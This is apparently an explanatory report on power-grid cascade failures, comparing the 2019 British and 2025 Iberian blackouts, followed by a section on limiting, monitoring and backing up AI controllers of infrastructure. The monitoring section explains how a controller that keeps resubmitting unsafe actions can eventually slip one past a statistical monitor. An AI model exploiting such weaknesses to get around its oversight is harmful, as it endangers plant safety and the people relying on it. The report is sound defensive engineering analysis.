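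The later analysis found more long gaps between blackouts than the sandpile model of self-organised criticality predicts. It also found a seasonal pattern that the earlier analysis had not, with about 30% of blackouts occurring in July and August, compared with the 17% expected if they were spread evenly over the year. A model without seasons clearly leaves out something important, but the grid could still be drifting slowly towards the critical point, with heat and storms determining when a heavily loaded grid fails.

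Weron and Simonsen confirmed that blackout sizes have a power-law tail. In their data, blackouts that lose ten times as much power are about ten times rarer. Each tenfold range of sizes in the tail therefore accounts for roughly the same total loss, so planners cannot ignore the largest blackouts just because they are rare. Dobson and colleagues list similar power laws from Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China.

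That conclusion holds whatever produces the power law, including the optimised design that Stubna and Fowler proposed. The warning about preventing small blackouts has weaker support, because it depends on how grids evolve between failures. Dobson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how close real grids are to the long-term balance in their model.

*A study of cascading failures in real and synthetic power grid topologies* (Spiewak, Buldyrev and colleagues, 2016) simulated the loss of one heavily loaded line in a 13,135-node model of the western US grid. Over a broad range of conditions, the grid either kept more than 90% of its supply or fell below 80%, with few outcomes in between. This distribution differs from a power law, which includes many blackouts of intermediate size.

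The outcome depended mainly on the lines' tolerance, which is the maximum load a line can carry divided by its initial load. Most lines were also guaranteed a minimum capacity. At tolerances below 1.3, losing one of the most heavily loaded 10% of lines always caused a large blackout. A tolerance of 1.3 means a line can start out up to about 77% full. Large blackouts were still possible at 1.9 but very unlikely at 2, where lines started out at most half full.

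These thresholds are probably too pessimistic for a real grid. The simulated grid did not meet the N-1 rule, and Spiewak and colleagues say that removing one line from it is like removing two from a grid that meets the rule. The model also gives every line the same tolerance, whereas OPA strengthens lines that have failed. This difference may explain part of the disagreement about failure sizes. The CASCADE model produces a similar split between small and total failures when its loading is above the critical point.

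Before the large blackouts in this model, there was a quiet period in which few lines had failed and the grid still delivered more than 95% of its power. This period was longer when lines had more tolerance. Added tolerance therefore gives operators more time to stop a large cascade, as well as making one less likely, though the simulation measures time in steps rather than minutes. Spiewak and colleagues found that protecting the most important lines from an initial failure could reduce the risk as much as adding tolerance everywhere, and protecting those lines may be cheaper for some grids.

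### Are large accidents inevitable?

Perrow thought major accidents were inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He also thought that adding safety devices could make matters worse, because each one adds new parts and interactions. Large failures also recur in the OPA model, but there the cause is growing demand, which keeps using up the margin even though engineers respond to every blackout.

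Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, challenged Perrow by studying organisations that had avoided serious accidents in dangerous work, including US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a Californian electricity company. These "high-reliability organisations" put safety ahead of output, trained constantly, kept spare staff and equipment, and encouraged people to report small mistakes. Managers ran routine work through the normal hierarchy, but in an emergency authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. This shift in authority offers a way around Perrow's conflict between central and local control.

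The evidence does not settle the dispute. An organisation with a 1% chance of catastrophe each year has an 82% chance of avoiding one for 20 years, so a good safety record may be luck. But no number of safe years could disprove Perrow's claim that an accident will happen eventually. Good design can also explain part of a good record. Air traffic control is one of the best examples of high reliability, but Dulac and colleagues point out that its designers deliberately loosened the coupling between sectors.

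The Balkan blackout suggests that each side is right about a different stage of the cascade. Twelve minutes passed between the first two line failures, which might have been enough time for well-trained dispatchers to reduce the flows if their systems had shown the danger. The next three lines tripped within 31.5 seconds, too fast for any dispatcher to respond. By then, only spare capacity, slower relays or automatic load shedding could have stopped the cascade.

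## Two grid failures compared: Great Britain in 2019 and Iberia in 2025

On 9 August 2019, Great Britain's grid disconnected about 4% of electricity demand after a series of power-station failures, and network companies reconnected everyone within 45 minutes. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost all their power, and full restoration took up to 16 hours. Official investigators did not attribute either event to AI. Automatic load shedding operated both times, but the British failure was mostly graceful and the Iberian one was brittle.

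### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

At 16:52:33, lightning struck a 400 kV line in Cambridgeshire. Such strikes are common, and protection systems cleared the fault within 80 milliseconds. But the disturbance set off a series of other failures, which Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) reconstructs.

| When | What failed | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Small local generators whose protection reacted to a shift in the voltage waveform | 150 MW |
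| Within about a second | Hornsea 1, an offshore wind farm whose voltage control became unstable | 737 MW |
| Within about a second | A steam turbine at the Little Barford gas power station, after conflicting speed readings | 244 MW |
| Soon afterwards | Small generators whose protection reacted to how fast the frequency was falling | 350 to 430 MW |
| Over 30 seconds | Unexplained changes in supply and demand | 100 MW |
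| After about a minute | A gas turbine at Little Barford, because of high steam pressure | 210 MW |
| At a frequency of 49 Hz | Probably more small generators | 200 MW |

The total loss was at least 1,990 MW, but the grid operator held reserves for only 1,000 MW. The British security standard requires cover for the largest loss from a single credible fault. Here one fault led to several losses almost at once, as in the earlier example of two nuclear units that trip together. Providers also failed to deliver some of the reserve. Utility Week's *Frequency response performance 'inadequate'* (2020) reported a 14% shortfall among those that had to respond within ten seconds.

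Even so, the frequency stopped falling at 49.1 Hz after 25 seconds and began to recover. Later losses pushed it below 48.8 Hz, where relays disconnected 892 MW of demand and 1.15 million customers. The frequency was back above 48.8 Hz within 0.2 seconds and reached 50 Hz within five minutes of the strike. The disconnection was only the first of nine possible stages of load shedding, according to *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020) by E3C, a committee of government, regulator and industry.

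The demand cut was close to the 990 MW gap between the generation lost and the planned reserve. But the transmission grid gained only about 350 MW of relief, because roughly 550 MW of local generation disconnected at about the same time. Investigators did not know whether the load shedding had disconnected those generators, as it can in Victoria, or something else had. In either case, an operator who counted on the full nominal relief from the remaining eight stages could have got far less.

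Trains were the worst-affected service. When the frequency fell below 49 Hz, on-board protection shut down 29 trains around London. The railway's supply standards set a lower operating limit of 47 Hz but require normal operation only between 49 and 51 Hz, and the protection settings appear to follow the narrower range. Drivers restarted some of the trains, but 22 stayed locked out until a technician could reset them. Passengers had to leave 30 trains, including some trapped behind the stranded ones. The railway cancelled 371 services completely and 220 in part, and delays continued into Sunday, two days after the lightning strike.

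The frequency dip lasted minutes, so the trains could have resumed almost at once if their software had allowed an automatic reset, which the manufacturer plans to add in an update. Backup power supplies at some water pumping stations also did not start automatically, and several thousand customers had trouble with running water.

### Voltage and reactive power

Britain's shortage of generation lowered the frequency, whereas the Iberian collapse began with high voltage. Voltage depends on reactive power, which is measured in megavars (Mvar) and describes the energy that moves back and forth in an alternating-current circuit without doing useful work. Coils, such as those in motors and transformers, store energy in a magnetic field and return it twice in every cycle. Capacitors do the same with an electric field, storing energy while coils return it. By convention, coils absorb reactive power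 and capacitors produce it. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and producing it raises the voltage (Bialek, 2026, *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*).

A transmission line does both. Its net production is roughly

$$Q=bV^2-xI^2$$

where $V$ is the voltage, $I$ the current, and $b$ and $x$ are constants of the line. Suppose a line produces 60 Mvar and, at full current, absorbs 100. At half the current it absorbs only 25, so it goes from absorbing 40 Mvar overall to producing 35. Lightly loaded lines therefore push the voltage up. High voltage also feeds on itself, because a rise from 400 to 435 kV increases the first term by 18%.

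Reactive power is hard to send over long distances because a large flow needs a large difference in voltage between the two ends, so operators have to control voltage locally. Extra generation almost anywhere on a grid can support its frequency, but a power station in northern Spain can do little to control the voltage in Granada.

Conventional power stations can adjust their reactive power continuously, and so can the inverters that connect wind and solar plants, if their owners set them up to. Shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power, are usually either on or off.

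### Iberia, 28 April 2025

Wind and solar plants, mostly in the south-west, were supplying about 70% of Spain's generation that day. Only ten conventional power stations were providing continuous voltage control, and few of them were in the south-west. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) notes that fewer voltage-controlling units were scheduled that day than on any earlier day of 2025. One station had become unavailable the night before, and its replacement did not connect in time.

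In the half hour before the collapse, power and voltage oscillated twice. Investigators traced the first oscillation, which lasted about five minutes, to the converter controls of a plant in southern Spain. The second was a known pattern in which generators in Iberia swing against those in eastern Europe. Operators followed an agreed procedure, reducing exports to France and reconnecting lines inside Spain. They also disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage was low during the oscillations.

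These steps damped the oscillations but raised the voltage. Lower exports reduced the current in the lines, and the reconnected lines took current from the others, so the network absorbed less reactive power. At 12:32 the oscillations had gone and the voltage on the 400 kV grid was below 420 kV, well within Spain's limit of 435 kV.

The voltage then started to rise. Over the next minute, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, smaller wind and solar plants lost 208 MW, and net demand on local networks grew by about 317 MW. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) identifies three large disconnections that followed.

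| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia starts to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding begins |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are out of service |

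Each disconnection removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power and reduced the current in the lines. Both effects raised the voltage, which caused more plants to disconnect. The direct-current link to France, which was still exporting Spanish power, tripped at 12:33:24, and the grid collapsed. Digital Substation puts the lost demand at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal.

### Where the voltage margin had gone

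Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. At Spain's limit, the margin before generators were allowed to disconnect was therefore 0 or 5 kV. Under Portugal's limit of 420 kV, the same generators would have had a margin of 15 or 20 kV.

However, the wide range does not explain the first large trip. Modern Power Systems reports that the voltage on the 400 kV side of the Granada transformer was 417.9 kV at that moment, which would have been acceptable even in Portugal. The overvoltage protection was on the 220 kV side. Investigators also found that many plants' protection settings did not follow the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. Some settings disconnected plants at voltages they were required to withstand, and some acted instantly instead of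 waiting for a brief spike to pass.

Spain's renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so the reactive power they absorbed stayed in proportion to the power they generated. If a plant that absorbs 20 Mvar for every 100 MW cuts its output from 300 to 200 MW, it absorbs 40 Mvar instead of 60, even if the voltage is already too high. In voltage-control mode, it could absorb more as the voltage rose. Portugal requires plants above 1 MW to help control voltage, and no generator there disconnected before 12:33:18. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) says that Spain's grid operator had identified the gap in Spain and was waiting for the regulator to approve new rules.

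The conventional stations did not make up for it. Several large ones reached the required level of reactive power less than 75% of the time, and Spanish rules imposed no financial penalty for falling short.

At 12:32, about 58% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors was connected. Staff switched the reactors by hand and did not have time to connect the rest. In France, about half of such equipment switches automatically. EPRI also describes a fault in Sweden in 2022, when 35 devices switched automatically in quick succession and helped prevent a collapse.

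The parties disagree about how much each weakness mattered. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, blames plants that disconnected too early or absorbed too little reactive power (*The SO presents its report*, 2025). It also says its daily planning always assumed that every plant met its obligations. That assumption left a common failure out of the model and made the margin look larger than it was.

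EPRI's review, which two Spanish power companies sponsored, focuses more on how Red Eléctrica ran the grid. Operators took more than 100 manual switching actions that morning. EPRI warns that such rapid changes can outpace automatic security checks, which typically run every five or ten minutes. In recorded calls that one of the sponsors supplied, Red Eléctrica's staff said that the south lacked plants with voltage control and that the market's cost ranking was an obstacle to bringing in more. EPRI adds that, by Red Eléctrica's own account, emergency measures were taken in order of competitiveness rather than effectiveness.

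This is the most direct sign in either event that cost limited the margin, though it comes from a review paid for by companies with a stake in the outcome. Spain's regulator opened investigations into Red Eléctrica and the large power companies in April 2026, and Bialek knew of no results by August.

### Why load shedding could not stop the cascade

In Iberia, the frequency fell far enough to trigger load shedding only after the voltage cascade had removed more than 2,500 MW. By then, generators were disconnecting because the voltage was too high, and cutting demand did nothing to keep them running.

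Load shedding also raised the already high voltage in Iberia. Many customers' machines absorb reactive power, and disconnecting them removed that absorption and reduced the current in the lines. Bialek notes, however, that blocking load shedding would not have prevented the blackout. The shedding schemes in both countries worked as their rules required, so the problem was what the rules covered. The expert panel recommended that defence plans also respond to fast changes in voltage.

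Larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the Iberian cascade, but more inertia would not have. In the panel's simulations with added inertia, so many generators disconnected so quickly that Iberia still fell out of step with the rest of Europe. Heavy spending on inertia would have given an operator protection against the British event but little against the Iberian one.

### How gracefully each grid failed

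Measured in megawatts, the two disturbances were of similar relative size before load shedding began.

| | Great Britain | Iberia |
|---|---|---|
| Generation lost before load shedding | At least 1,990 MW, or about 9% of demand | More than 2,500 MW, or about 8% of demand |
| Demand lost | About 4% | 100% |
| Full restoration | 45 minutes | About 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain |

In terms of the earlier ceiling on losses, Britain lost a little under half a point of service for each point of disturbance, and Iberia lost more than twelve. Because these figures come from different grids, they don't show how losses on a single grid grow with the size of the disturbance. Lost megawatts are also a poor measure of the Iberian disturbance, since the damage came from losing reactive power. A grid can lose service gradually when generation falls short but collapse suddenly when voltage rises too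 high, so engineers have to test for each separately.

Britain did less well at keeping important functions running. The first stage of load shedding cut off Newcastle airport and two hospitals, although their backup generators worked. Ofgem wants local network companies to consider how to avoid disconnecting critical sites so early. In Iberia, every hospital lost its grid supply and relied on backup power, while traffic lights, card payments and mobile networks failed across large areas.

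Recovery was harder in Iberia because no working grid remained to reconnect customers to. Engineers had to start some power stations without outside supply, build small separate grids around them and join these together. Several attempts failed, and those regions had to wait for power from their neighbours. Telephone systems at some local networks and power stations also failed. NESO's *Future-Proofing GB's Power System* reports that half of demand was back by 22:00, more than nine hours after the collapse.

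At the scale of Europe, however, protection contained the failure by disconnecting the lines to France, which lost only about 7 MW of demand and one nuclear power station. The disconnection also removed Iberia's strongest connection to a healthy grid, although the two grids were already out of step by then. As with a generator that protects itself, whether the action counts as a success depends on whose service one measures, Iberia's or the rest of Europe's.

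The British result does not show that Britain would have survived a cascade of rising voltage. NESO says that British rules require voltage control from all types of generator, including renewables, and that since 2019 it has introduced compliance checks every five years. These are advantages, but NESO was assessing its own grid and wrote before the expert panel had finished. UKERC warns against complacency and notes that providers of grid services underperformed in both events.

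### What faster automatic control might have changed

We can only infer how an AI controller would have performed in either event. In Iberia, a faster response would probably have helped. The voltage began rising almost a minute before the first large trip, and another 19 seconds passed before the second. That was too little time for staff to choose and connect reactors by hand, but plenty for an automatic switch. About 42% of the reactor capacity was still available, though some of it may have been too far away to help. A local device that measures voltage can do this switching without AI.

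A model-based controller might have acted before any relay reached its limit. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) describes a method that predicts which plants will trip next on overvoltage and looks for fast changes in reactive power that would prevent those trips. In simulations, including one of a 2,000-node grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, it flagged, before the relays acted, every event that led to a further trip. On four smaller test systems, its actions prevented those trips whenever the method judged prevention feasible. These results suggest that a fast remedy can exist, but they depend on the controller knowing the relays' settings.

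In Spain, a controller would often have had the wrong information. If it relied on the official rules, it would have expected plants to stay connected up to at least 435 kV and treated 417.9 kV as safe. It would also have lacked measurements from most rooftop solar systems, which neither Red Eléctrica nor local networks could monitor or control. Faster computing would not have supplied the missing information. Even after a year of investigation, the experts could not explain most of the trips in the third group.

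The controller's choices would also have depended on its objective. If its task had been to damp oscillations at the lowest cost within a voltage limit of 435 kV, it could have chosen much the same steps as the operators and taken them sooner. The operators' steps left all voltages within the permitted range at 12:32. To choose differently, the controller would have needed an objective that gave value to reactive power held in reserve or accounted for the consequences of a plant disconnecting early.

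Fast automation also contributed to the problem. ENTSO-E found that some renewable plants could change their output so quickly that the effect on voltage was comparable to switching equipment on or off. When a plant with a fixed power factor moves rapidly to a new market schedule, its reactive power changes just as rapidly. An AI system that made every plant respond faster to prices would therefore have tightened the coupling between the market and the grid's voltage, unless it also limited how fast output could change.

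In Britain, the grid lost more than 1,130 MW within about a second, and no controller could have replaced it because the operator had not bought enough reserves. A controller would also have had little warning of how the small generators would behave, because neither the national operator nor the local networks monitored their output in real time.

Earlier disturbances could have revealed some of these hidden weaknesses. EPRI reports that overvoltage had repeatedly disconnected generators and customers in Spain before the blackout, including a large customer at about 10:30 that morning. The expert panel recommends that grid companies investigate every unexpected generator trip in normal operation and correct faulty settings. A learned controller could also be trained on records of these trips to account for plants disconnecting below their official limits, provided that someone records the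 voltage and relay setting each time.

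## Limits, backup controllers and human takeover

Operators cannot find every error in an AI controller's model, but they can limit the damage from those they miss. They can restrict what the AI changes, keep a simpler controller ready, and make sure people have the time and practice to take over. Each measure reduces efficiency somewhat, and many fail when one part of the system hands control to another.

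### Limits on what the AI may change

The simplest measure is to let the AI move a set point only within a fixed range and at a limited rate. Stewart and colleagues recommend that utilities keep AI within safe operating parameters and apply stricter controls where a mistake could do more damage.

In a hypothetical reactor, the interlock trips at 3,000 kilopascals. The AI may choose any pressure set point from 2,600 to 2,850 and change it by up to 5 kilopascals a minute. If the AI's software fails and keeps raising the set point, the set point takes 50 minutes to cross the full range and stops 150 kilopascals below the trip. If the most profitable pressure is 2,910, the owner gives up the extra profit from the last 60 kilopascals.

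The rate limit also slows the AI's response to real trouble. Lowering the set point by 150 kilopascals, for example, would take half an hour. Engineers can apply the limit only to changes in the dangerous direction, provided they know which direction that is. This can be hard to determine when a change reduces one danger but increases another. In Spain in 2025, cutting electricity exports damped the grid's oscillations but raised its voltage.

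Limits on individual variables do not rule out dangerous combinations. A reactor may tolerate high pressure or high temperature but not both together. Limits on individual plants have the same problem. If 100 plants are each allowed to change their output by 10 MW in a minute, one model that controls them all could change total output by 1,000 MW in that minute without breaking any plant's limit. Britain's whole reserve in August 2019 was 1,000 MW, so a grid operator would also need a limit on the total change.

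### Switching to a simpler controller

Run-time assurance adds a monitor that watches the plant while the AI runs it. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. Its monitor hands control from the advanced controller to a simple, verified one when the plant nears the edge of its safe region. *GURU* (2026) notes that engineers have used this design in aircraft flight control and spacecraft.

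Control has to switch to the backup while the backup can still keep the plant safe. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) calls the states in which it can do so the backup's recoverable region. For a rover whose backup only brakes, these are the states in which the stopping distance is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle.

The same idea works for a water tank. A hypothetical tank has a surface of 500 square metres and must keep 3 metres of water in reserve. A learned controller saves money by pumping when electricity is cheap, and the backup controller simply starts every pump. At a peak demand of 600 cubic metres an hour, the level falls by $r=1.2$ metres an hour with the pumps off. The monitor checks the level every $T=5$ minutes, the pumps take $\tau=15$ minutes to start, and the reading $L$ may be wrong by $e=0.1$ metres. The monitor must switch to the backup when

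$$L-e-r\,(T+\tau)<3$$

which happens at 3.5 metres. If it waited for a reading of 3 metres, the level could drop to 2.5 before the pumps took effect.

The threshold prevents the AI from using half a metre of water, or 250 cubic metres, to shift pumping to cheaper hours. If the pumps started in 5 minutes, the threshold could drop to 3.3 metres, and the AI could use 100 cubic metres of this water. A better backup therefore gives the AI more freedom. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) extend this approach by letting the monitor choose among several backup controllers to suit current conditions. Their system, for mobile robots that follow a path, stayed safe when they injected faults.

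Repeated switching is a common failure. If the monitor returns control as soon as the tank passes 3.5 metres, the learned controller may turn the pumps off, and the monitor will turn them on again at the next check. This wears the pumps out quickly. Returning control only at 4.5 metres guarantees at least 50 minutes between takeovers at the same peak demand. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) instead uses a time limit, which requires the inflow switch in its simulated water tank to keep each setting for at least three time steps.

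A backup can also become outdated, because the proof that it is safe holds only for the demand assumed at the time. Suppose peak demand grows to 900 cubic metres an hour while the pumps can deliver only 700. The learned controller fills the tank before each peak, so nobody notices the shortfall. Then the learned controller fails, and the monitor switches to the backup at 3.5 metres. The water level can drop to 2.8 metres before the pumps start, and it keeps falling by 0.4 metres an hour with every pump running. After three more hours of peak demand, it is down to 1.6 metres.

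*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, proposes using failures that engineers find in testing to set the monitor's thresholds. For the tank, engineers would have to repeat the tests whenever demand or pump capacity changed.

### Filters that correct individual actions

A safety filter leaves the AI in control and changes only its unsafe actions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines a perfect filter as one that intervenes only if an action would immediately take the system out of its largest safe set, which contains every state from which the system can stay safe indefinitely.

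One practical method uses a control barrier function $b(x)$, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter picks the action closest to the AI's proposal $u_{\text{AI}}$ that meets a condition on how fast $b$ may fall:

$$\min_u\ \|u-u_{\text{AI}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot b(x,u)\ge-\kappa\, b(x)$$

The plant may approach the edge quickly while it is far away, but once it reaches the edge, where $b=0$, it may not go any further. The constant $\kappa$ sets how abruptly the filter intervenes.

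For the tank, $b=L-3$. If demand is 600 cubic metres an hour, $\kappa$ is 0.5 per hour and the pumps respond immediately, the condition on the pumping rate $q$ becomes

$$q\ge 600-250\,(L-3)$$

At 4 metres the filter requires at least 350 cubic metres an hour. If the AI proposes 200, the filter raises it to 350 and no higher. At 3.2 metres the minimum is 550.

The demand figure of 600 comes from the model. If demand is really 700 and the AI always pumps the minimum, the level settles at 2.6 metres, well below the limit, even though the filter always enforced its condition. A designer can use 700 in the formula instead, but then the level never falls below 3.4 metres in ordinary conditions, so the AI loses the use of 200 cubic metres of storage.

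A barrier condition of this kind covers only the present moment. With demand at 900 and pumps that deliver 700, once the tank level is below 3.8 metres, the condition requires more than the pumps can supply, and no permitted action remains. A predictive safety filter allows an action only if it can use the model to find a series of later actions that would keep the plant within its limits and bring it to a state the backup can hold. If the model includes a three-hour peak, the filter ensures that the tank holds at least 4.2 metres when the peak begins.

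Predictive filters normally need an accurate plant model. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead trained the filter's parameters by reinforcement learning, keeping a mathematical form that allows a formal safety certificate. In numerical tests, their filter was safer, intervened less and needed less computation than a conventional predictive filter. An owner who trains a filter this way should test it in conditions it was not trained on, because the AI most needs correcting there.

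A filter does not always reduce performance. In the 2017 water-tank simulation, all the learning programs found the best policy, and those with a safety shield found it much sooner. But a filter will intervene often at a plant whose most profitable operating point is on a limit. Jäger and colleagues warn that filters can cause chattering, a rapid back-and-forth between corrections, which would wear out valves and breakers.

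### What a monitor can and cannot detect

Companies often retrain AI models and would like to do so without repeating the whole safety case. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions under which the safety guarantee can depend on the monitor alone. The AI must have no other route to the actuators, the backup must be sound, and every action in the set the monitor approves must be safe.

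Testing each proposal separately gives a weaker guarantee. If a statistical test wrongly passes an unsafe action 5% of the time, and the AI keeps submitting unsafe actions until one passes, the chance that one gets through after $k$ independent tests is

$$1-0.95^k$$

or 40% after 10 attempts and 92% after 50. The AI doesn't have to be hostile for this to happen. Language models and search-based controllers often try many options as a matter of course.

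Small risks also add up over time. A monitor that decides every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year. Wan and colleagues add up the risks of single decisions. With that method, each decision's risk must be below about one in ten million to guarantee a yearly risk below 1%.

Faster computing cannot make up for missing measurements. For two plant states that require different decisions, Wan and colleagues proved that

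$$\alpha+\beta+\delta\ge 1$$

where $\alpha$ is the risk of approving an unsafe action, $\beta$ is the chance of failing to approve a useful safe one, and $\delta$ measures how well the available information separates the two states, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If the tank's only level sensor sticks at 4 metres, true levels of 4 and 2.5 metres give the same reading, so $\delta=0$. A monitor that keeps its risk at 1% would then have to refuse useful actions at least 99% of the time, even when the tank really is at 4 metres.

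A monitor that relies on the AI's sensors misses the same faults as the AI. A filter that simulates the physics of each action, like the one in the language-model tests described earlier, can be exact and still approve a dangerous action if its starting measurements are wrong. A cheap float switch that measures a tank's level independently may improve safety more than a more elaborate monitor.

### Protection that does not depend on the AI

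IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, requires designers to keep protection separate enough from normal control that a control fault does not disable the protection. In practice, this usually means separate sensors, logic and valves, along with regular tests.

Separating the protection layer from the control system can make accidents much rarer. Suppose control fails once in ten years and the protection layer fails to respond one time in 100. If these failures are independent, an accident happens about once in 1,000 years. But if one in ten control failures comes from a sensor that the protection layer also uses, and so disables both, an accident happens about once in 90 years.

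Efficient operation can have a similar effect even when the protection layer is fully independent. An AI that runs the plant closer to the trip point may trigger the protection once a year instead of once in ten years. With the same equipment, an accident then happens about once a century. An owner should count trips before and after installing the AI, because a rise means the plant depends more on its last defence.

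Independent protection requires duplicate equipment and testing, which cost money, and false trips stop production. It can also harm the network, as it did when it disconnected the Spanish generators to protect them from high voltage. If the AI could read the trip settings but not change them, it could take such disconnections into account.

### A backup with the same fault

A 2023 failure in British air traffic control combined several of these problems, though it involved ordinary software, not AI. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), on 28 August the system that processes flight plans for NATS, the air traffic company, received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route passed two places with the code DVL, Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France. The software matched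 the code to the wrong place, so its calculated route had the aircraft leaving British airspace before entering it. The system then shut itself down to keep corrupt data from reaching the controllers.

The backup took over, ran the same software on the same plan, and shut down as well. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds. The backup had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, which protect against hardware faults. Each time engineers reconnected the system, the message queue sent the same plan again and caused another shutdown. NATS took more than four hours to call the manufacturer, which then found the solution in about 30 minutes.

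Shutting down protected safety, and the review found no safety incidents directly caused by the failure. But the shutdown disrupted more than 700,000 passengers' journeys and cost an estimated £75 million to £100 million. NATS defends the design, arguing that the software could not determine whether one plan or many were faulty. The system had processed more than 15 million plans without encountering this combination, so its long record of success was no evidence that the backup would help.

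The usual protection against shared faults is design diversity, meaning backups that work differently from the main system. According to *GURU*, it is the established defence in nuclear plants, where the main worry about digital controls is a software fault common to every identical copy. NATS uses different software for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar, but says the cost of developing and verifying it is the main obstacle elsewhere. Stewart and colleagues recommend combining AI models of different designs or keeping traditional controls as a backup. Traditional controls are probably safer, since two models trained on the same records can have the same gaps.

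### Buffers and islands

Buffers loosen the coupling between parts and give every other safeguard more time to work. *The Pump Scheduling Problem* (2022) describes a water utility whose tanks hold up to 10 metres of water and whose operators keep at least 3 metres for unexpected events. With no pumps running, 3 metres in the example tank would last two and a half hours at the original peak demand, but only an hour and 40 minutes at the new, higher peak. Operators should therefore measure a buffer by how many hours it would last at current demand.

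Keeping a tank full uses electricity and can also let the water go stale, so the same utility lets the level fall during the day. Stored information can become outdated too. NATS stores four hours of flight data but estimated that it would have to restrict flights after about two hours, because staff could not enter changes to the plans fast enough.

Optimisation can use up a buffer, like other safety margins. The learned controller in *Data-driven Predictive Energy Optimization in a Wastewater Pumping Station* (2019) saved energy by keeping the wastewater close to the first alarm level, and pumped it down when forecasts showed more water coming. This works as long as the forecast is right. Keeping a fixed reserve of empty storage uses more energy but still helps when a storm isn't forecast.

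Islanding means splitting a network so that a healthy part can run alone when the rest fails. Suppose a region uses 1,000 MW and generates 850 MW. If the surrounding grid collapses and the region disconnects in time, it has to cut off 15% of its demand and can keep supplying the rest. If it had been importing 600 MW because imports were cheaper, it would have to cut off 60%. The mandatory load-shedding steps in continental Europe could remove only 45%, so the island would probably collapse as well.

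Keeping an island viable therefore means paying extra to run local power stations when imports are cheaper. An AI that schedules generation will cut that expense as waste unless the share of imports is limited. The island also needs its own control of frequency and voltage. Iberia had already lost control of its voltage when its lines to France disconnected in 2025.

### What people lose when they stop operating

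When no automatic measures are left, a person has to take over. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained that automation makes this harder because designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave operators the rest, including rare emergencies. Operators then get little practice in routine control, but need above-average skill when something has gone wrong.

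A person who has only watched the process for months may correct too strongly or too late and set it oscillating, like the overreacting tank controller described earlier. Operators who only watch also lose track of the plant's condition. Bainbridge reports that people who controlled plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Watching for rare faults does not keep operators familiar with the plant, because even a motivated person cannot concentrate on an almost unchanging display for more than about half an hour.

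Bainbridge also objected to graceful degradation in automatic controllers, because a gradual decline is hard to notice, and wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously". This is compatible with graceful failure of the infrastructure, since service to customers should decline gradually while the controller should signal its own problems at once. Stewart and colleagues suggest a separate watchdog that tracks the AI's input data and processing time and raises an alarm when either looks abnormal.

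*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes the same loss of skill in automated work generally. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends the concern to AI and adds that newcomers who start with it may never acquire the skills. Bainbridge had the same worry about the first automated plants, because their staff had learned the process by running it by hand and their successors might not.

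Some of the best measurements of how people perform without automation come from outside infrastructure. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI assistance came into routine use and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or effort could explain part of the drop. Among 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent flying predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total experience did.

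Gan and Gan also use a model to show that an owner may have sensible reasons to let staff skills decline. The better an automatic checker works, the less people add while it is running, so the organisation spends less on practice. In their numerical example, a better checker raises the share of errors detected from 86.8% to 99.3% while it works. When it first fails, staff catch 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for staff who had a poorer checker. These figures come from chosen assumptions, not from a real plant, but they show how a company that picks the AI with the best record could be left with the weakest fallback.

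### Time available and time needed

Whether people can take over depends on how much time they have and how much they need to notice the problem, understand it and act. The table compares the time available in several cases.

| Situation | Time available | What people could do |
|---|---|---|
| Example tank with 3 metres of water, no pumps running | 2.5 hours | Find the fault and start pumps by hand |
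| NATS after flight-plan processing stopped | About 2 hours | Restrict flights before manual updates fell behind |
| The Balkans in 2024, between the first two line failures | 12 minutes | Reduce flows, if they already understood the danger |
| Iberia in 2025, between the first two large trips | 19 seconds | Almost nothing |

The operators Bainbridge described needed more than twelve minutes just to get a feel for a working process. Bainbridge concluded that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

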